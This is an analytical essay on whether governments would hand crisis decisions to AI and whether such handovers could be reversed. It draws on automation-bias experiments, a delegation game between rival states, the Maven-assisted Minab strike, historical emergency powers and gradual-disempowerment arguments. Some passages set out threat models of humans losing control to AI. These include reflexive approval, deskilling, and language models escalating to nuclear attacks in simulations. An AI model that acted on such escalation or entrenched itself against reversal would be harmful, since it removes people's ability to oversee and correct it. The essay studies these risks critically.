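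Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After a suggestion from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer. This rose to 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. The AI was often right, so changing an answer doesn't by itself show bias. People were also at least as willing to follow a human analyst as an AI when the researchers described both as well tested, so the experiment partly measured ordinary deference to advice.

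The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. Someone who can't see the tail has a good reason to take advice, however much time they have.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

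By the paper's count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, but that figure probably overstates their distrust of AI. For the public, the count covers 1,592 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is encouraging, and their training may explain it. But the two surveys were three years apart, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways. The comparison also left out the harder rounds, so it doesn't show how time pressure affects people. And answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit is very different from making decisions in a war.

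### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested time pressure more directly. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which gives up judgement on one question but not the power to decide. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

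In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026). Those who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

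The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

Time pressure clearly lowered accuracy, but it did not make people use the chatbot more or follow its wrong advice more often. The experiment may understate how deadlines affect officials, because opening a chatbot and typing a question takes much of the 30-second limit. In a control room where the screen already shows a recommendation, following it is the quickest option.

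The third experiment had 450 participants and no time limit. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time, but they rejected it more often than people who got neither pay nor feedback (42.3% compared with 20.0%).

Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so it isn't clear which helped. This matters in emergencies, when officials usually have strong reasons to get a decision right but may not find out for a long time whether they did. For example, after a grid operator blacks out a district to stop a failure from spreading, nobody can observe whether the failure would have spread. Shaw told Dolan that puzzles in a controlled setting demonstrate the effect but don't show how people use AI elsewhere, and that the next step is to study settings with higher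 stakes.

Time pressure may matter more when organisations design their procedures than when individuals follow them. If a shutdown has to happen within a second, the system's designers have already decided that no engineer will approve it, so the engineers' psychology hardly matters. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot missile system, which killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and the organisation's practice was to default to the automatic settings. In such a case, better-trained operators would help only if the procedure gave them time to object.

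### The argument from rivalry

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a government might design its procedures to hand decisions to AI even if it would prefer not to. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's head of AI.) In their account, organisations first use AI for small tasks because it saves time. Once AI sets the pace of operations, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. Essential systems come to depend on it, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. A military that then gave up AI would be no match for one that kept it. Officers might still approve each action, but their approval could become "a reflexive click".

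They also expect rivalry to make officials accept large risks, and they compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to the other side would be worse than risking nuclear war. They argue that similar reasoning could persuade officials to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

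Most of this describes gradual disempowerment, but a crisis could lead a government to surrender control deliberately. If it learned during a military standoff that a rival had automated its air defences, it would have to decide quickly whether to do the same.

A simple game makes the argument easier to examine. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human control of military decisions or delegate them to AI. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair:

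| | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human control, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. Delegating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept human control. A state that then took back control alone would drop from 2 to 1. So even if both systems had a working off switch, a state could lose enough by using it that delegating would count as surrender.

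The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4, which assumes that a state gains a lot from being the only one to delegate. Suppose accidents, such as an AI system attacking the wrong country's aircraft, reduce that payoff to 2.5. If B keeps human control, A now gets 3 by keeping it too and only 2.5 by delegating, so mutual human control becomes stable. Mutual delegation is also stable, because a state whose rival has delegated still gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by keeping human control.

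The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will keep human control. Keeping control is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, or 1 + 2*p*. Delegating is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Keeping control is therefore better for A only if it is fairly confident that B will do the same, with *p* above two-thirds.

Fear makes it harder to keep human control. If a frightened government decides that facing a faster enemy would mean defeat rather than just a disadvantage, its payoff for being the only side to keep human control might fall from 1 to 0. It would then need to be 80% sure, instead of 67%, that its rival would keep human control too, at a time when it probably trusts that rival less than usual.

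Accidents could also make human control the better choice regardless of what the rival does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "flash war", in which a minor AI mistake sets off destructive reprisals before anyone can intervene. If that risk pushed the payoff for mutual delegation below 1, a state would do better to keep human control even against a rival that had delegated. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which all five language models tested escalated conflicts between imaginary nations, and most occasionally resorted to violent or nuclear attacks. Those models are years behind the current ones, however, and leaders' choices in the game depend on how risky they believe delegation to be.

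### What verification would have to do

Reliable verification of what a rival is doing could make each state confident that the other is keeping human control. In the version of the game with accidents, that confidence is enough for both to keep it. In the original version, delegating is worth one point more to A however sure A is that B will keep human control, so inspections help only if being caught has consequences. If B would respond by delegating too, A would gain one point for each year it delegated undetected and lose one for each year afterwards, compared with mutual human control. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating quickly.

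Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts helped verify compliance with a treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The experts developed equipment that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether an AI system will escalate a conflict. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent, and it still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. As with AI, private companies do much of the relevant work, the knowledge is widespread, and most of it has peaceful uses.

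Human control is especially hard to inspect. An inspector could count the officers at their consoles but couldn't easily tell whether they think about what they approve. A software update could also remove them from the process overnight. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states could share parts of their systems, such as code and logs, and monitor how much computing power military AI uses. These measures might detect large changes, but a program that automatically approves every recommendation needs hardly any computing power.

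States still have a reason to bargain over human control. Fujimoto and Benz argue that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep it. This fits the game, in which a state gains when its rival keeps human control, whatever the state itself chooses. It gains two points in the original version and at least half a point in the version with accidents. Governments have begun to make political commitments to human control, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would fear the other's secret work. They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage against any state that tried to dominate through AI.

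The game also exaggerates how stark the choice is. A state could let AI intercept incoming missiles and still require a person to approve any attack on another country. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend putting less emphasis on human approval of every minor engagement and more on human approval of severe or escalatory attacks. This would keep much of the speed advantage, though commanders might struggle to tell minor engagements from escalatory ones during a war.

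### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best recent case of AI speeding up military decisions. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

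Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues write that before the war, an American army unit of 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a large reduction in staff makes delegation tempting. It could also make delegation hard to reverse, since an army that let the extra staff go would have to recruit and train people again.

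A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war. If 50 teams had worked around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to judge targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues say these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected how much uncertainty human commanders had decided to accept.

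On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

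If Petraeus is right, people formally kept the decision and Maven only made recommendations. It isn't known whether they examined the recommendation in this case or merely approved it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record of it. That seems to have been the underlying problem, and a human planner using the same record could make the same error. But faster targeting means acting on more records. If one record in a thousand were badly out of date, for example, and nobody caught the errors, 1,000 targets would produce one such strike on average and 13,000 would produce 13.

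After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This somewhat supports the idea that relying on AI leads to relying on it more. The added AI could also be a sensible precaution, since a program that flags old satellite images doesn't choose targets.

The war also gives reason to doubt that speed is as valuable as the argument from rivalry requires. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't settle whether faster targeting reliably wins wars. If it doesn't, the payoff for delegating alone is smaller than 4, and leaders who understood this would have less reason to delegate.

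### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes.

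TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others responded by temporarily limiting access to their sites. AI had helped to find the flaws, but researchers reported them, the maintainers released the fixes, and each organisation decided whether to restrict its own sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks. This may mean that the fear was exaggerated, or that the fixes and restrictions worked.

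So fear of fast, AI-assisted attackers doesn't have to lead people to put AI in charge of the defence. But website owners had an unusually easy alternative, because they could restrict a site for a day and then reopen it with little lasting harm. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure often can't install fixes promptly because it has to run without interruption. In the invented country with the failing grid, switching everything off until the engineers had repaired the software would cause the blackout officials were trying to prevent, so they would have a much stronger reason to accept an automated defence.

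### Why officials rarely hand over crisis decisions openly

Openly giving AI the final say in a crisis still appears to be rare. Kahn and colleagues write that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development, and that the United States and other countries have policies to ensure human oversight of the use of force. Outside the military, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, discuss how AI could help researchers with problems such as preparing for interconnected shocks. They describe its role as collecting data, making predictions and assisting decisions, but their report is about science, so it is only weak evidence of what governments do.

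Fear of blame is one likely reason officials hesitate to hand decisions to AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act. A minister who put an AI system in charge of the grid would probably take the blame if it blacked out a hospital. The minister would probably be blamed less for leaving the engineers in charge as before, even if they reacted too slowly and the blackout was worse.

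Severe crises are also uncommon and unlike one another, so leaders have few chances to see how well an AI system handles them. Leaders may need to explain a mistake to a hostile government. Fujimoto and Benz argue that if an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, its owners might be unable to convincingly explain it or promise that it wouldn't happen again. A leader who wants to avoid a war therefore has a reason to keep a person responsible.

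Officials can still rely on AI privately. If an official asks a chatbot what to do and then signs the order, public records show only that the official made the decision. Military secrecy hides more of this reliance, and even suppliers may not know how governments use their systems. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the Minab strike, but The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in it.

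Once officials have delegated a decision to AI, fear of blame could also discourage them from taking it back. Leaving the system on would then be the default, so a minister who switched it off and put the engineers back in charge would have to explain the change if the power failed the next day.

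## Are powers granted in an emergency given back, and would AI be different?

Governments usually give back most of the powers they take in an emergency, but often not all of them, and some leaders use emergencies to end democracy. Governments that gave powers back usually did so because courts, parliaments, voters or officials could still insist on it. An AI system might be easier to remove than a human ruler because it has no army or heirs. But it would be harder to remove if people had lost the skills needed to replace it, or if the government no longer needed the people who wanted it gone.

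### Rome and Weimar

The Roman Republic let one official take command in a crisis. On the Senate's advice, a consul named a dictator for a particular task, often a war, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. According to a partly legendary story, Cincinnatus beat an invading army in 458 BC and was back on his farm after about two weeks. Rome appointed dozens of dictators over the next 250 years, and none is known to have turned the office into permanent rule.

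The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, without its earlier time limit, after capturing Rome with his own army. He resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar first held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, later received it for ten years, and in early 44 BC became dictator for life. Conspirators killed him within weeks, but the Republic never recovered.

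The six-month limit on Roman dictators probably mattered less than whom their soldiers obeyed. The early dictators led citizens who went home after the campaign, and the dictators then had to live among the senators who had put them forward. Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers depended on their general for land and money, so nobody in Rome could force either man to give up power.

Germany's Weimar Republic relied on its parliament, the Reichstag, to end emergency rule. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend basic rights when public order was in serious danger, but the Reichstag could cancel them. President Friedrich Ebert used the article more than 100 times in the early 1920s, and the republic survived. In July 1930, however, the Reichstag cancelled a budget decree, and President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version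 of the decree. After that, the right to cancel was a much weaker check on the president. In 1932, Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

Germans were therefore used to rule by decree when Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February. The next day, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. The decree had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. On 23 March, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was hardly free, since the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber.

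An expiry date on emergency powers only helps if the people who vote on renewal can still refuse. The Enabling Act was due to expire in April 1937, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and a Reichstag full of their own supporters renewed it.

The emergencies in Rome and Weimar are famous because they ended badly, but India's ended better. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, jailed opponents and delayed elections. She called an election in 1977, lost it and left office, and the new parliament made emergencies harder to declare.

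### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argued that the state's power grows during most crises and shrinks afterwards, but not to its old level. He called this a ratchet, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction.

American taxes during the Second World War fit this description. Federal tax revenue rose from 9.8% of GDP in 1941 to 17.3% in 1943, according to *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024). It was still 14.7% in 1946, so about two-thirds of the increase remained after the war. The paper also describes earlier work by Roel Beetsma and others on why the government kept the money. On this account, voters had wanted more redistribution since the Great Depression, and the war gave the government the tax system to pay for it. Nobody had to plot to keep the emergency powers, because people already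 had another use for them.

Elsewhere the evidence on spending is mixed. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tested for a ratchet, in which government's share of the economy rises more in bad times than it falls in good ones, using Swedish and British data going back to the early 19th century. They found some asymmetry between good and bad years in Britain after 1948, but it came from spending that grew quickly in good years, which a crisis theory does not predict. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending. *Crises and government* (2018) found, however, that government was larger five years after a currency crisis, and larger still after ten.

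Higgs replied to such tests in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008). He complained that economists had treated his claim as only about spending, when it was also about the scope and power of government. His example, which would not show up in a budget, was the generation of ambitious Americans who worked in government during the Second World War and went home with contacts and a taste for power that shaped foreign policy for decades.

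A claim about attitudes and contacts is hard to disprove, but part of Higgs's reply can be tested. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found, as Higgs would expect, that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. Britain's wartime identity cards are a small example. The government introduced them in 1939 and didn't abolish them until 1952, by which time dozens of public bodies had found uses for the register.

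### Do emergencies damage democracy?

About nine in ten national constitutions now have emergency provisions, so researchers can compare many cases. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a democracy with a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, for example, would have a 7% chance in an emergency and would still probably not decline.

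An earlier version of the research put the increase at 59%, so the estimate depends a good deal on choices about data and method. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the researchers counted 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Democracy collapsed in 86% of the declines that coincided with a state of emergency, but the article gives no equivalent figure for declines without one, which may also have often ended in collapse.

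The main difficulty in judging how emergency declarations affect democracy is that leaders who already want to weaken it have more reason to declare emergencies. A war or an attempted coup can also damage democracy whether or not anyone declares one. Good Authority describes how Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used emergency powers after a failed coup in 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Turkey had been moving away from democracy before the coup attempt, so the emergency probably sped up the decline more than it started it. The emergency formally ended in 2018, but parliament soon wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a similar case in India, where emergency measures in 2018 and 2019, followed by a constitutional change, effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

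The COVID-19 pandemic provides some direct evidence of selection. Governments can suspend some human rights obligations in an emergency by filing a formal notice called a derogation. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that states whose democracy was already in decline were more likely to file one. Most states did not use derogations to increase abuses. Emergencies therefore seem to pose the greatest danger under governments that were already dangerous.

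Strict constitutional rules don't always restrain governments in an emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 (about one in seven) unlawful. Autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because governments that expect a refusal are tempted to bypass the chamber.

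### What happened to pandemic powers?

The pandemic is the nearest thing to a worldwide test, because almost every government took emergency measures at about the same time. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg tracked 144 countries and scored each from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, police abuse, limits on parliament and measures with no end date. Ordinary lockdowns did not count. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) reported how many countries fell into the best and worst groups:

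| | Mar–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major violations | 37 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| No violations | 17 | 21 | 28 | 32 | 34 |

The number of major violators fell by almost half within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments never give up emergency powers. But nearly all of the fall came in 2020, and the number then stayed at about 19. This looks like a ratchet, although the pandemic was not yet over in June 2021, so some of these governments may have stopped their violations later. The index also measures abuses rather than legal powers, and a government could stop abusing a power but keep it. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) counted 43 countries that had emergency measures with no time limit in December 2020.

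They also found no relationship between violations and reported deaths from COVID-19, so countries that broke democratic standards don't seem to have saved lives by doing so. Governments that silence journalists may also under-report deaths, which would make the violators' death tolls look lower than they were.

Countries postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. Most of the delays came in the first few months, and every democracy that postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 set a new date.

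Courts took back many of the emergency powers. In Lesotho, the prime minister declared an emergency and shut down parliament in March 2020. The High Court ruled the closure illegal in April, parliament met again, and the country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed parliament. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele ignored three court rulings against arbitrary arrests and later arranged a purge of the judges. Kolvani and colleagues found that 39 of the 144 countries had placed moderate or major limits on their legislatures at some point. Taking powers back can also do harm. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that courts sometimes made governments drop quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

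### Three algorithms that governments withdrew

Governments have also given decisions to algorithms and taken them back, sometimes within days and sometimes only after years. The fastest case began in an emergency, when the British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. A statistical model, much simpler than modern AI, then gave each school a spread of grades based largely on its results in earlier years, and the ranking decided which student got which grade. An excellent student could miss the top grade because nobody at that school had recently earned it.

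A-level results, which decide university places, came out on 13 August. Almost 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Very small classes, which are more common in private schools, mostly kept their teachers' grades, so the system looked even less fair. Students protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government replaced the model's grades with the teachers'. The share of top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for thousands of extra students.

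Australia's Robodebt scheme took far longer to stop. From 2016, an automated system compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while on benefits. The system treated this apparent income as evidence of a debt, which the recipient then had to disprove.

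Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, a tribunal ruled against some individual debts, but the government did not appeal, which kept the question out of higher courts. The government conceded in the Federal Court only in November 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. After 2013 press reports about organised benefit fraud, politicians wanted stricter checks. A risk model selected applications for officials to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Removing the model alone would not have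 ended the harm, because much of it came from people and the law.

| | Exam grades | Robodebt | Childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the main reversal | 4 days after results | About 3 years | About 6 years |
| Who saw the problem | Everyone affected, on the same day | Individuals, at different times | Individuals, at different times |
| What people could compare the decision with | Their teacher's grade | Old payslips, if they had them | Very little |
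| What the government could use instead | Teachers' grades, already collected | Manual checks, which recovered less money | Manual checks and more lenient rules |

The exam case moved quickly because hundreds of thousands of families discovered the problem together, with university places at stake that week. The ministry also had another set of grades on file that it could use instead. The Australian and Dutch victims learned of their debts one at a time, and many officials and neighbours assumed they had cheated. Their governments expected to save money, so they had a reason not to look too closely.

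The complexity of the algorithm does not explain the difference. Robodebt's central mistake, a division by 26, was easy to check but still took years to correct. People could not see the mistake because of how the agency treated them, and a simple formula can be just as hidden as a neural network. Somebody eventually exposed all three of these systems, but nobody knows how many similar ones are still running.

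### Why AI might be harder to remove

A government can only return a decision to people who are still able to make it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that skill can fade quickly. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel, and looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

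That is a fall of about a fifth in roughly the time the invented country's 90-day grid law would last. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. For example, the centres might have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas for doctors to find when they worked alone. The fall did remain after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. The study also doesn't show whether the skill comes back with practice, which is what a government trying to reverse a delegation would most want to know.

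A skill can disappear even if nobody who has it gets worse at it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that once people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to train them. A grid operator might lay off none of its engineers and still find, ten years later, that nobody had applied to replace those who retired.

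According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI decisions in government may also become too complex for people to review without more AI. A legislature that wanted to know whether its AI grid system had performed well might then need another AI system to find out, perhaps one from the same company.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that elections are only part of the reason governments listen to people. States also need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and rulers know that citizens can refuse. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might disobey an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. They also point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

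If AI did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from AI companies, and machines could do much of the policing and fighting. The state would then lose little by ignoring its citizens. It could keep holding elections, but it would no longer be under practical pressure to do so. Because states compete, a government that kept people in these jobs for their own benefit might fall behind one that didn't.

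If this is right, a government served mainly by machines would have less to fear from people refusing to obey, so an emergency power that it wanted to keep would be harder to take away. Lesotho's High Court had no soldiers, so its ruling worked because officials and politicians obeyed it. Indira Gandhi left office because enough people would have refused to serve her if she had stayed, or at least because she had to consider that they might.

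One weakness of the argument is that politicians in most democracies court pensioners, who do little paid work and rarely serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else. Norway is a better counterexample because it became a democracy before it became rich from oil, and it stayed one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive even when the state's income no longer comes mainly from its citizens' work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and clerks. No state has ever been able to do without its people as workers and soldiers, so there is no direct evidence for or against the argument.

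The argument also describes a distant stage, when a government no longer needs its citizens. One AI system on a power grid would only free it from needing a few hundred engineers, who could otherwise have threatened to walk out.

### Why AI might be easier to remove

Many human rulers keep emergency powers because they enjoy power, fear prosecution if they lose it, or hope to pass it to their children. The kind of software that might run a power grid need not have these motives, and it has no army sworn to be loyal to it, as Sulla had. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that AI systems don't form independent power bases or take bribes, as long as people control them successfully.

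Organisations also withdraw AI that disappoints them. Klarna went back to hiring people for customer service when quality fell. The American property company Zillow used an algorithm to decide what to pay for houses, and closed that business in 2021 after buying thousands for more than it could sell them for. McDonald's ended a trial of AI order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs in 2024. The Dutch government had to stop using SyRI, a system that searched combined records for possible welfare fraud, after a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that it violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

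These organisations could easily go back to using people, though. Customers complained or money ran out, and people were available to do the job. The withdrawals are little evidence of what would happen with a system that performs well for years while the capacity to do the work without it declines. Such a system would also have human defenders, including the company that sells it and the officials whose costs it has cut. Robodebt had no goals of its own, and it lasted for years because ministers and civil servants defended it.

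Whether AI would differ from human rulers therefore depends on why a power persists. If it persists because someone refuses to give it up, AI should be easier to remove, unless powerful people are using it. If it persists because people have reorganised their work around it, as with American wartime taxes or British identity cards, AI could be harder to remove than most laws, because training staff such as control-room engineers to take over takes longer than repealing a tax.

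### Day 90 on the power grid

The legislature in the invented country must decide by the 90th day whether to renew the AI system's authority over shutdowns. Courts and elections still work, and the system has no army, so the situation is unlike Germany in 1937. The exam case suggests that the legislature could end the system's authority within days if the public demanded it and the engineers were ready to take over.

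The public may not demand that control be returned to humans, since families who lose electricity can't tell whether a human engineer would have prevented the outage. Complaints would arrive piecemeal, as they did with Robodebt. A nationwide blackout would be different because everyone would notice it at once.

Whether the engineers are ready depends on what the operator did during the 90 days. If it kept them on shift and had them run the grid by hand every week, removing the AI system would add little risk, and the vote would be a real choice. Suppose instead that it laid them off, and that hiring and retraining would take four months. If the chance of a serious blackout were 1% a month with the system and 5% a month without it, the risk over those four months would rise from about 4% to about 19%. A minister would need a strong reason to accept that just after a wave of attacks, and would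 probably ask for another 90 days.

The same choice would return at the next vote, when the engineers would be further out of practice and more of them would have other jobs. If retraining then took eight months, the risk of a serious blackout during the change would be about 34%, compared with 8% if the system stayed. Taking back control would therefore be more dangerous than before, even if public fear had faded.

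The record of past emergencies suggests that the legislature would probably compromise. It might let the AI system order shutdowns only during an attack and require an engineer's approval at other times. That might return most of the power to people. But if the operator had no engineers who could judge the system's proposals, the approval would be a formality, and the system would have more power in practice than the new law gave it.

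## Could someone create or exaggerate a crisis to bring about a surrender?

Soldiers and politicians have staged or exaggerated threats to win support for wars, and someone could try the same to win support for giving AI control. This would probably be harder, because the danger would have to make people want an AI system in charge instead of a general. AI systems can now out-argue expert human persuaders, but researchers have tested this mainly on opinions about policy, which is a different task from convincing a country that it faces an emergency.

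In the invented country with the failing grid, the vote on day 90 depends on what legislators believe about the danger. Few of them could work out for themselves how many attacks the AI system had stopped or how likely a blackout would be without it. They would rely on figures from the ministry, the grid operator or the system's supplier, all of which might favour renewal.

### How a danger becomes an emergency

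The German energy experiment used the idea of securitisation, which comes from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Léonard and Kaunert explain that calling something a threat to survival is only a "securitising move" until an audience accepts the claim. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares such claims to bets and promises, because saying the words changes the situation as well as describing it. Once most people agree that hackers threaten the nation's survival, a legislator who asks what the defences will cost can look irresponsible.

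Scholars disagree about how much has to follow. Floyd quotes the 1998 book's strict definition, which requires emergency action and "breaking free of rules". Stritzel (2007) quotes a later one by Buzan and Wæver, which requires only that the audience's acceptance make a call for exceptional measures possible. The 90-day law might meet only the looser standard, because the legislature passed it by an ordinary vote. A society could therefore surrender control without anyone breaking a rule.

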